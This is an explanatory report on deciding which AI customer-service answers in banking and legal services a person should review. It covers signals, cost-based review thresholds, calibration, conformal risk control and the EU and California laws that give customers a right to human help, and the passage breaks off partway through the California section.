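# Deciding which AI answers a person should review in financial and legal customer service

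## What it means to triage AI-generated answers

Banks, brokers, insurers, law firms and advice charities have begun to let AI systems answer their customers. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that compose a reply to whatever a customer types. Some can also act on an account, for example by freezing a card, changing an address or moving money. Having a person read every reply before it went out would undo most of the saving, but a firm that read none would learn of its mistakes from complaints. Firms therefore use triage, which means sorting AI-handled interactions into those that proceed unreviewed and those a person must see.

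Such assistants are already common in finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 74% of the financial firms it surveyed had AI customer support at the pilot stage or beyond (82% of fintechs, 67% of established institutions). A bank with a small pilot counts as much in that figure as one that uses AI to answer most of its chats. Customers are warier. In April 2026, Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's retail finance regulator, and found that 26% regarded tools such as ChatGPT as a reliable source of financial information or advice. The question was about general-purpose tools, so trust in a bank's own assistant may differ.

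Suppose a customer calmly tells their bank's assistant that they do not recognise a £420 card payment and now cannot cover the rent. The assistant replies that pending payments usually clear in three days. That may well be true of pending payments in general, but it does not address the customer's claim that someone else spent their money, or their trouble paying the rent. If the payment clears, the £420 is gone. The customer's message shows no anger, and the reply looks fine when read without it.

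### Where a person can step in

In pre-send review, a person approves or corrects the AI's answer before the customer sees it. Only this arrangement can stop the three-day reply from reaching the customer, and it can also stop a wrong payment before the money moves. However, it slows replies. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed Alibaba customer-service chats in which the average gap between a customer's message and the reply was about 15 seconds. A reviewer who has to read the conversation, check the account and rewrite the answer will rarely be that fast. Reviewers also have limited attention, and *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, warns that oversight weakens when they have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

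A handoff passes a live conversation from the AI system to a person. The three-day reply may already be on the customer's screen, but a person who takes over within minutes can still block the card and open a dispute before the customer has waited three days. How much harm a handoff can prevent depends on its timing, and the Alibaba study is the best evidence here on timing. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers on its shopping platform Taobao either to handle all chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent on the standardised ones. Workers took over 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent handled under supervision. A monitoring algorithm triggered most of these handoffs, either because the problem exceeded what the agent could do (44% of all supervised chats) or because the customer showed frustration or doubt (9%). In the other 12%, the worker stepped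 in unprompted.

Wang and colleagues compared each kind with similar chats that a human had handled from the start. Chats handed off for technical reasons ran 19% longer, but their ratings and repeat contacts were no worse. Chats handed off for frustration ran 41% longer, their ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days was 6 percentage points higher. The frustration alarms tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who answered them wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier in the chat, ratings fell by a smaller amount, 0.52 points.

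The study randomised workers rather than types of chat, so customers who became angry may have had harder problems, even though the researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics. The result still counts against using anger as the main cue for a handoff, and it suggests that the common advice on timing is right. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a paper on the design of AI agents, recommends that the system start the handoff itself, before a frustrated user has to ask repeatedly for a person, and that the person taking over receive a summary of the conversation and of every action the AI has taken or attempted.

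The last checks happen after the customer has received the answer. Staff read a sample of finished conversations, follow up complaints, or compare what the assistant told customers with what happened on their accounts. In the £420 case, a check the next morning could still prevent most of the harm, since the bank can ring the customer. By a month later, the payment has gone through and the customer has missed their rent, so the bank can only compensate them and look for other customers who got the same reply.

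Firms can combine these points, and supervisors increasingly expect them to. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, argues in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that human checks belong at many places in a chain of AI steps, not only at the end. She was referring to back-office work such as credit assessment, but the reasoning also applies to a chat, where an early misreading of the customer's problem affects every later answer.

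### What a firm can measure

A signal is anything measurable about an interaction that a firm uses to decide whether a person should review it. Possible signals fall into four groups.

One basis for triage is the model's uncertainty about its own answer. A system can attach a confidence figure to a reply, or generate the reply several times and check whether the versions agree. A confidence figure helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Even a well-calibrated figure may reflect whether a statement is generally true rather than whether it fits the customer's case. The sentence about pending payments is common and mostly accurate, so a model could give it high confidence even though it does not fit the case.

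The customer's words and tone make up another family of signals: anger, repetition, a request for a human, and what people disclose about their lives. Firms and regulators call customers vulnerable when circumstances such as illness, debt or bereavement make harm more likely. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the £420 case, an assistant at the British bank NatWest. The assistant questions customers who report a suspicious payment and sorts each report into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A separate component checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs the customer to another channel, such as a specialist phone line.

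Emotional qualities are harder to grade than factual ones. The NatWest team had a language model and the bank's own experts grade the same test conversations. The model and the experts agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters like factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and likely frustration. That is not far above the 50% expected from random yes-or-no grades.

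Answers can also be triaged by the subject of the conversation and its legal or financial exposure, including how much money or which right is at stake and whether a deadline applies. Mills expects disputed transactions, possible fraud and complex complaints to remain among the cases most likely to need human approval, review or escalation. This is a forecast based on consultation with the industry, not a measurement. Triage by subject has the practical advantage that the subject does not depend on how upset the customer sounds or how sure the model is.

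The remaining family is what the AI did on the account. The firm can read this from the action log, which records the agent's operations in the firm's systems, not what it told the customer. An action's size and reversibility both matter. Mills anticipates more automation for steps that are routine and easy to undo, and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or material to the customer's outcome. Inaction can matter too. The log shows no card block or dispute after the three-day reply, which is a reason to review that reply because the customer had claimed an unauthorised payment.

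The £420 message is calm and the model's confidence is probably high, but its wording suggests hardship and it concerns an unauthorised payment. A firm that checked only for anger and low confidence would not send the conversation for review.

### Fixed triggers and scores

A firm can act on a signal in two ways. A fixed trigger sends an interaction to a person whenever a stated condition holds, regardless of any score. It suits conditions where a single occurrence is enough to justify review, such as a claim of an unauthorised payment. A scored signal produces a number, and the interaction goes to a person only if that number exceeds a threshold. This suits matters of degree, such as a customer's growing irritation.

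A fixed rule determines what happens once a case is recognised, but it doesn't guarantee recognition. A program still has to identify "I don't recognise this" as a claim of an unauthorised payment, and it will sometimes fail. A strict rule is in effect loose if the program misses many of the cases it covers.

Some systems mix the two. In the customer-service system of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), routing signals can only propose a handoff. A deterministic rule then decides whether to hand off, based on counts of how often the system has asked for clarification and how often a request for a person has come up. The counts reset when the conversation moves to a different scene. The design guards against a handoff triggered by one stray keyword, which seems sensible for most shop queries. But such a rule needs an exception for the £420 message, since a customer may report a fraud once, briefly,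 and then accept the answer.

### Why finance and law are different

Customers usually discover a shop assistant's wrong answer about a parcel quickly, because the parcel does not arrive. The Alibaba researchers could reasonably judge quality by customer ratings and by repeat contacts within seven days. Neither measure works well for a pension transfer or a tenancy dispute. A saver who gets a wrong answer about a transfer may give the chat five stars and not discover the error until retirement.

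Words can also have legal consequences in these fields. A customer who tells a bank that they did not make a payment can place the bank under a legal duty to act, whether or not they use the right term or raise their voice. Time limits for reporting a loss, answering a court letter or appealing a decision keep running while a customer waits, so an assistant that tells someone to wait can do harm even if its statement is accurate in general. The firm may also have to explain its decisions long afterwards. Mills points out that in regulated activity a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another, which is hard if nobody can reconstruct why one conversation went to a person and a similar one did not.

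### Counting the mistakes

Triage can produce a false positive, where the system flags an interaction that does not need review, or a false negative, where it fails to flag one that does. Some papers treat a correct AI answer as the "positive" case, which swaps these labels, so their figures need converting before comparison. The invented counts below describe a week at a bank with 10,000 AI-handled conversations.

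| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 340 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,460 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all interactions that need review, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Recall, the share of interactions needing review that the system flags, is 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged interactions that needed review, is 160 of 500, or 32%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The number of false negatives, 40, is the hardest figure in the table to obtain, because the bank learns of them only if someone reads a sample of the 9,500 unflagged conversations or if customers complain.

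A single figure hides most of what the table shows. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into small programs of yes-or-no questions for a language model, includes a check on handoffs. The model answers whether a person was warranted and whether the assistant's last reply brought one in, and the conversation passes if the two answers match. That is enough for judging a single conversation. Over the whole invented week, however, the bank's triage would pass 96.2% of the time, while a system that never flagged anybody would pass 98%.

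Handoff counts also depend on how a handoff is defined. Under the *SCOPE* check, giving customers a phone number to call does not count as a handoff, but at NatWest, directing a customer to a specialist phone line is one of the intended outcomes.

Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for the NatWest handoff component, from the bank's own tests with a set of trigger phrases. They do not say what share of the test cases called for a handoff, and precision depends heavily on that share. If it was half, 90% precision and 90% recall imply that the component wrongly flagged 10% of the conversations that needed no handoff. In a set of 10,000 conversations where only 2% needed a handoff, the same component would catch 180 of the 200 that needed one and raise 980 false alarms. Its recall would still be 90%, but its precision would be about 16%.

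## How a review threshold is calculated

A component that correctly flags 180 conversations but raises 980 false alarms may still be worth running, depending on what a review costs, how much harm an uncorrected error does and how often the reviewer notices the error. These quantities also determine where to set the threshold.

### The break-even point

Take a single AI answer. Let p be the probability that it contains a harmful error, and L the loss if nobody corrects that error. Without review, the expected loss is pL. Let c be the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and any harm from keeping the customer waiting, and let r be the share of errors that the reviewer catches. With review, the firm pays c for certain and still bears the loss from the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r)pL. Review is cheaper when

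c + (1 − r)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves c < rpL, so review pays when

p > c / (rL)

If a review costs £4 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, c/r is £4 ÷ 0.8 = £5, and the threshold is £5 divided by the loss. The 80% is an assumption that each firm would need to check against its own staff.

| Loss if the error stands | Review when the chance of a harmful error exceeds |
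|---|---|
| £10 | 50% |
| £200 | 2.5% |
| £5,000 | 0.1% |

An answer about a £10 fee is worth checking only if it is more than 50% likely to be wrong, and no answer is worth checking if the loss is below £5. For the £420 card payment, the threshold is 1.2%, and counting the missed rent would lower it further. At a bank where 2% of all conversations need review, the card payment conversation would be worth reviewing even if it looked no worse than average.

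A program should decline to classify an item whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek restate it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error carries a loss of 1 and declining a loss of 0.2. The program answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the loss from declining vary from case to case, which suits a bank because waiting for a reviewer harms some customers more than others.

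Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the calculation for any yes-or-no decision, using a cost for each of the four possible outcomes. For review, these are:

| | Answer is harmful | Answer is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Review | c + (1 − r)L | c |
| No review | L | 0 |

Elkan's threshold is the extra cost of flagging a fine answer, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of leaving a harmful answer alone. Here that is c / (c + L − c − (1 − r)L), which simplifies to c/(rL). Elkan also warns against measuring the four costs from different starting points. A manager might enter no staff cost for reviewing a harmful answer because reviewing it was the right decision, but the reviewer's time costs £4 whether or not the answer is harmful. This mistake would lower the threshold from 50% to 33% for the £10 fee, but would barely change it for the £200 loss.

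Many classification programs flag a case at an estimated probability of 50% unless someone changes the setting. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, says this default is most likely not optimal.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language models that must either act or ask a person. They work with the probability that the model is right, and prove that the expected cost is lowest when the model escalates below a confidence of

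1 − (labour cost / error cost)

The proof compares the labour cost of a review with the expected cost of acting without one, which is the cost of an error multiplied by the chance of being wrong. The model should escalate when the review costs less. This is the rule above with r = 1, because the proof assumes that the reviewer is always right. If a review costs £4 and an error costs £200, the threshold is 98% confidence, or a 2% chance of error. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, each review prevents less loss, so the threshold rises to a 2.5% chance of error. The theorem describes what a model should do, but telling models the costs did not reliably make them do it.

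The threshold also depends on what the reviewer does with the answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The stronger model is right with probability q, whether or not the small model would have been, so it can get a task wrong that the small model would have got right. Handing over is therefore worthwhile only when the small model's chance of error exceeds (1 − q) + c/L. With q at 0.8, a £4 cost and a £5,000 loss, the threshold is 20.1%. That is about 200 times the 0.1% threshold for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and leaves correct answers alone. A bank should therefore measure how often its reviewers spoil correct answers, as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

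Estimating c and L takes judgement. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides whether to trust a language model's content-moderation verdict or send it to a person. They calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when errors drove customers away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Neither method transfers directly to a bank, because hourly pay doesn't account for the customer's wait, and lost business doesn't include errors that customers do not notice, such as a wrong answer about a pension transfer.

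### Rare errors and a limited number of reviewers

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which 2% need review (the base rate). A detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning it flags 5% of the conversations that don't need review. It catches 180 of the 200 that do and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800, so 27% of its 670 flags are correct. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on AI workflows in which a cheap screening model decides what a larger model should re-check, uses the same three rates in its cost analysis. The share of items escalated is the base rate times recall, plus the remaining share of items times the false-positive rate. Here that is 1.8% + 4.9%, or 6.7%.

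Reviewers would spend most of their time on good answers, but the detector could still be worth having. The 670 reviews cost £2,680 and, if reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, stop 144 errors. The reviews pay for themselves if the average error costs more than about £19. However, precision is an average over all the flagged conversations, and the threshold should depend on the least suspicious one. A queue can be worthwhile overall even if many conversations near the threshold are not worth reading.

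If the reviewers can handle only 300 conversations a day, the simplest response is to raise the threshold until 300 flags remain. The invented figures below divide the 670 flags by subject. In this example, the conversations most likely to contain an error are the ones where an error does the least harm.

| Subject | Flags | Chance of error | Loss per error | Expected loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
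| Small fees | 300 | 40% | £20 | £8 |
| Card payments | 270 | 20% | £200 | £40 |
| Pension transfers | 100 | 6% | £5,000 | £300 |

If the bank raises the threshold, all 300 reviews go to questions about small fees. Reviewers see 120 errors, catch 96 and prevent £1,920 of losses. If the bank ranks conversations by expected loss instead, reviewers see all 100 about pensions and 200 about card payments. They see only 46 errors and catch about 37, but prevent £30,400 of losses. Recall falls from 60% to 23% while the losses prevented rise almost sixteenfold, so a bank that compared the two methods by recall alone would choose the one that prevents less loss.

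Some firms do not know what a review costs, only how many they can do. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses that situation and traces it back to a 1957 paper by Chow. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy is a cut-off on expected loss whether a firm puts a price on each review, caps the average loss among unreviewed answers, or fixes the share of answers it reviews. A staffing limit therefore acts like a higher price for review. In the example, reviewing the last card conversation that fits within the limit costs £4 and saves £32 (80% of £40). Each extra review would be worth £28 until reviewers had covered the remaining 70 card conversations, and £2.40 after that. The bank can compare those figures with the cost of hiring.

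*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when the number of review places is fixed, only the order of the scores matters, so a poorly calibrated score can still select answers well. This holds if every error costs the same, but calibration matters again once the bank multiplies each score by a different loss. Suppose a detector understates small risks and reports 6.4% for fees, 0.8% for card payments and 0.02% for pension transfers, the three subjects in the table. The order of the probabilities has not changed, but the expected losses are now about £1.30, £1.60 and £1.00 respectively, so pension transfers drop from first place to last.

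*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that reviewers can fix some kinds of error better than others, so the ranking should also reflect whether intervention would help and what it would cost. In its benchmark test, where reviewers could see 20% of answers, this ranking scored almost the same as ranking by risk alone on the main measure of wrong-answer exposure. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

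### Combining several signals

A bank will usually have more than one detector, and the easiest way to combine them is to flag a conversation when any detector flags it. If three independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations, the probability that none of them flags a given good conversation is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. The combined false-positive rate is about 14%, and the example bank's false alarms rise from 490 a day to about 1,400. To keep the combined rate at 5%, the bank would have to lower each detector's false-positive rate to 1.7%.

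Recall rises too. If each detector catches 60% of the conversations that need a person, at least one of the three catches 94%. Requiring two of the three to agree would give 65% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.7%, both better than a single detector. But these figures assume that the detectors are independent, which is unlikely. A frustrated customer with a complicated problem may set off detectors for tone, repetition and complexity at once. The extra detectors then add fewer false alarms and less recall than the calculation suggests. A bank can measure the overlap by running all its detectors on the same labelled conversations.

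The alternative is to train a small model that turns all the signals into one probability. Bachar and colleagues did this for content moderation and got a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than with any single measure of uncertainty. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports only marginal gains from combining several confidence measures on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. Bachar's team also used flags for missing evidence and unclear policy, and this greater variety of signals may be why combining them helped more.

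### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula assumes that a stated 2% chance of error really is 2%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in a model's confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. For the £200 loss, review is worth its cost when confidence is below 97.5%. If the model overstates its confidence by five points, the effective threshold falls to 92.5%, and an answer with a 7% chance of error goes out unreviewed. Its expected loss is £14, compared with £6.80 after review. For the £5,000 loss, the same bias lets through an answer with a 5% chance of error, with an expected loss of £250, compared with £54 after review. Underconfidence sends reviewers answers that don't need checking.

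Because errors are rare, developers often train a detector on a set in which half the examples need review. This is a common cause of miscalibration, since the detector's probabilities are then far too high for real traffic. Elkan gives an exact formula for converting them to a different base rate, provided that nothing else about the cases has changed. If 2% of real conversations need review, a reported 50% becomes 2%, and a reported 90% becomes about 16%.

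Other distortions have no such formula. Some scores put cases in the right order but run too close to 0% or 100%, and for these Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by experiment. Bachar and colleagues did this, choosing the cut-off with the lowest total cost on data held back from training. A review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, so with perfect calibration and a perfect reviewer, the best cut-off would have been 36% confidence. Their search between 35% and 70% consistently found the best cut-off near 50%, which suggests that their scores were not fully calibrated and that the formula alone would have sent too few cases to people. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A bank could tune separate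 cut-offs for card disputes and pension questions, for example.

No threshold will catch errors that look just like good answers. Shaikh shows that, at the break-even threshold, miscalibration adds at most L times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability. Shaikh then ran a simulation in which some failing cases had the same signals as successful ones. When these made up 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37%. A bank in this position would have fewer cases to review even as its errors increased. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's settings, but the direction should be the same in other settings, because an error that looks like a success does not trigger a review.

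Good calibration is not enough either, as Shaikh points out. At the example bank, a system that gave every answer a 2% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which answers to review.

### Comparing thresholds on one curve

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens at every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of answers that go out unreviewed. Risk is the average loss among those answers or, if all errors count equally, their error rate. For the example bank, three points on the curve are:

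| Conversations reviewed | Coverage | Errors left unreviewed | Error rate among unreviewed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 2.0% |
| The 300 most likely to contain an error | 97% | 80 | 0.8% |
| All 670 flagged | 93.3% | 20 | 0.2% |

Between two detectors, the bank should prefer the one with lower risk at the coverage its review capacity allows. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues explain as the expected risk at a random coverage level. The area can mislead a bank that can review only 3% of its conversations, because it also reflects how the detector would perform if people reviewed 70% of them.

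Kotte gives a way to check whether a target is achievable before anyone tunes a detector. If the overall error rate is μ and the target error rate for unreviewed answers is α, the firm must hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers, however well it ranks them. To get from 2% to 0.5%, the example bank must review at least 1.5% of its conversations, or 151 a day. It can review 300 a day, which would be enough if about half of them contained errors, but only 40% of the best 300 its detector can select do. The minimum can be far higher for a weaker system. On one set of factual questions in Kotte's tests, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target would have meant holding back at least 78% of answers.

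### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Tuning a threshold on past conversations gives no assurance about the next one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that does, whatever the underlying model. In triage, a bank could use it to limit the share of conversations needing review that the detector misses. The bank first gathers a random set of n past conversations that needed a person. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

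(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the detector misses the next case. With 200 labelled conversations and a target of 10%, the threshold can miss at most 19. With nine, it cannot miss any. With eight, even a threshold that misses none fails to meet the target, because 1/9 is more than 10%, so the bank would have to flag everything.

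If the conditions hold, the chance of missing the next conversation that needs review is at most 10%, averaged over the random choice of labelled cases. The threshold is not much stricter than it needs to be. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on detecting polyps in medical images, also with a 10% target, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

Collecting the labels takes a lot of reading. At a 2% base rate, someone would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 200 that needed human review. Taking those 200 from the flagged conversations would require much less reading, but it would leave out the cases that the detector misses.

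The guarantee also holds only on average across all customers. Suppose one in ten of the conversations that need review involves a bereavement. A detector could miss 40% of the bereavement conversations and 6% of the others, and still meet the 10% target. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the method so that the guarantee can hold for chosen groups, including overlapping ones. A bank would still need enough labelled cases from each group.

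The basic method works only for a loss that never rises as the bank flags more conversations. The share of needed reviews that the detector misses meets this condition, but the error rate among unreviewed answers may not, because flagging good answers can raise it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for losses that can rise. Kotte uses a related method that certifies the error rate among released answers at a stated confidence level. At targets below 20%, the most successful version certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target. Many of the failures occurred because the models were wrong too often.

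### Why the guarantee fails when the traffic changes

Conformal risk control assumes that new conversations come from the same mix as the labelled ones, so that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Statisticians call this exchangeability. A guarantee about the share of cases missed breaks when the cases needing review start to look different, not merely when there are more of them. Suppose most of the labelled fraud cases involve customers who say they do not recognise a payment. A new scam then persuades customers to move the money themselves, and they ask the assistant when their transfer will reach the "safe account". A detector tuned on the old cases may score these messages low, and the 10% limit is no longer guaranteed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee loosens as the difference between old and new cases grows, but a bank seldom knows how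 large that difference is.

Kotte tested abrupt changes by setting a threshold on one dataset and using it on another where the models' error rate exceeded the target. The threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 such transfers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presented medical and mathematics questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders. A fixed threshold missed its target in 14 of these tests, and standard conformal risk control missed it in 4. The paper's own method met the target in all 16, but in 9 of them it approved no answers, which at a bank would mean sending every conversation to a person.

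Several methods partly correct this problem. If the bank knows how its mix of questions has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the old cases to match. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) presents a version for data that drifts or changes suddenly, and tests it mostly on simulated examples. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring a rolling window of recent cases and recalculating the thresholds once those cases have drifted too far. In Kotte's tests, a threshold that adjusted itself after each answer cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but did no better than a static one in the abrupt transfers. Recalibration takes little computation, but it requires people to keep labelling new conversations.

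### Losses that are hard to price

The main objection to the formula is that some losses have no sensible price. A tenant who misses the deadline to contest an eviction may lose their home, and a regulatory breach may affect many people besides the customer. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of a review is hard to set when errors do harm of a different kind, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption that costs are known and fixed as a limitation of their work.

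However, the formula needs only the ratio of the review cost, c, to the loss from an error, L. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary and that multiplying them all by the same number leaves the decision unchanged. A law firm can therefore set the ratio by deciding how many reviews it would accept to prevent one missed deadline. Any threshold it chooses implies a figure for that loss, even if the firm never states one. For example, if a review costs £4 and catches 80% of errors, a firm that reviews eviction answers only when the chance of error exceeds 10% is treating a missed deadline as a £50 loss.

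The loss estimate need not be precise either. If the loss is between £1,000 and £10,000, the threshold is between 0.5% and 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that a group of answers is wrong less than 0.05% of the time, the firm would need about 6,000 checked answers with no errors. Few firms will have that many for eviction questions, so a person should review every such answer, wherever the loss falls in that range. For a large enough loss, the formula therefore leads to a fixed trigger. But if 3% of the example bank's conversations met a trigger, they would fill all 300 review places.

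Where a trigger would catch too many conversations, the firm can instead set a minimum recall, such as 95% of all errors about deadlines, and choose the highest threshold that meets it. This still puts a price on errors, but the firm can judge that price after seeing how much review the target requires. Suppose raising recall from 90% to 95% adds 1,000 flags, ten of which contain an error. Reviewing them all would cost £4,000 and catch eight of the errors, or £500 per error caught. Managers can decide whether that is worth paying without first putting a value on a home. The objection is a good reason to distrust precise values of L, but not to ignore the loss when setting thresholds. The calculation does not apply where the law requires a person to handle a case.

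### Checking conversations that nobody flagged

The example assumes that the detector misses 20 conversations a day. A real bank would have to estimate that number from a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because the reviewer never sees an error that passes the screen. *Jev-LiteMAS* notes the same problem with its own screening step.

Small samples can easily miss rare errors. The example bank has 9,330 unflagged conversations a day, 20 of which contain errors. A random sample of 100 would miss all 20 about four times in five, and a sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about one time in ten. If the bank reads 300 and finds no errors, a standard rule of thumb gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate of 3 divided by the sample size, or 1%. The detector could therefore be missing as many as 93 conversations with errors a day, and its recall could be as low as 66%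 instead of 90%.

The bank can estimate recall better by pooling its checks over time. If it checks 50 answers a day for 60 working days, those 3,000 answers should contain about six errors if recall is 90% and about 26 if recall is 60%. That is enough to tell a good detector from a poor one, but not 90% recall from 85%. Reviewers will also overlook some errors in the sample. If they catch 80%, the bank can estimate the total by dividing the number they find by 0.8.

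These checks take reviewers' time from the ranked queue. In the example, 50 random checks a day would displace reviews of 50 card conversations worth £32 each in prevented losses, or £1,600 a day. The bank can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling high-loss subjects more heavily, as long as it records each conversation's chance of selection and weights the results to correct for it. Picking unflagged conversations because they look suspicious would find more errors, but it would not show how many the detector misses overall.

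Random checks can also find errors in answers that a ranking places near the bottom. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should review. When a person could review 20% of answers, rankings based on the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the errors that models had made with high confidence. Choosing 20% at random would catch 20% of those errors on average.

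The same checks provide the fresh labels that recalibration needs. Kotte argues that the self-adjusting threshold failed in the abrupt transfers because it received feedback only on the answers it had released. A bank without random checks has the opposite gap, because its reviewers see only the conversations that the detector flagged. If customers began asking about "safe accounts" and the detector scored their messages low, the reviewers would not see those messages.

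## Which customer statements the rules send to a person

When a bank sets a threshold for review, it decides how much harm it will risk to save a reviewer's time. In some conversations the bank has no such choice, because the customer has said something that triggers a legal duty. Most of these laws require a result, such as a refund by the next business day, and few require a person to produce it. Software may do so if it works.

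If the law requires a person, the bank has to hand the customer over to one once it recognises the statement. If the law requires a result, the bank can use a person or a program, as long as it checks that the result was achieved. In both cases, missing a statement can put the bank in breach, so the bank can't justify the miss by the cost of a review.

### Asking for a person when buying a financial service

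Consumers in the EU who buy a financial service online have a right to request and obtain human intervention before signing, if the seller uses online tools. The right comes from Article 16d of a directive on distance contracts, meaning contracts that a firm and a consumer make without meeting. In the text that the Council of the EU approved, the right continues after signing only "in justified cases". The help must be in the same language as the information that the consumer received before the contract.

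The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) lists chatbots and automated investment advice among the tools covered by the right to human help, and says this help should be free and available during business hours. It says the right could also apply after signing, for example when the contract is renewed, when the consumer needs further explanation of the terms, or when there are "major difficulties for the consumer". The preamble guides interpretation but is not binding, and neither it nor the binding text sets a time limit in minutes.

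If a customer makes the request before signing, the bank's rules must therefore always send it to a person. Requests after signing are harder to handle because someone has to decide whether the case is justified. A bank could train a classifier to decide, but I would be surprised if that saved much work.

The directive requires the seller to prove it complied with Article 16d, so a bank that refused a customer's request for a person would need evidence to defend the refusal. It is simpler to grant every request and record when a person joined.

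Where another EU law on a particular product has its own rules on explaining the contract, those rules apply instead of the directive's. The preamble lists the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution as examples. Consumer credit customers have a similar right to reach a person, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. An assistant that handles savings, loans and funds would have to identify the product before it could tell which right applied, which is another reason to treat all requests alike.

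The directive takes effect through national law, and many countries were late. Governments had to pass their laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). In January 2026, the European Commission sent formal letters to 21 member states that had not reported complete legislation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026). Ireland also missed the June date. Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules* dates the signing of the Irish rules to 30 June, while Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) dates it to 3 July. Under these rules, a firm that fails to provide the human help commits an offence, which the consumer protection commission or the central bank can prosecute.

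Another EU right depends on what the system decides, even if the customer never asks for a person. Inside Privacy notes that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, protects people from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and grants a right to human review. Explaining a fee is not such a decision, but refusing a refund without human involvement might be, so a bank should look for these cases in the assistant's action log as well as in the customer's words.

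### California's 15-minute duty

California's Assembly Bill 1609 (AB 1609) will set a time limit that starts when a customer asks for a person. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and it protects customers whose account address is in California. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

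During its regular business hours, a covered business must let customers ask for a human agent on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes of the request
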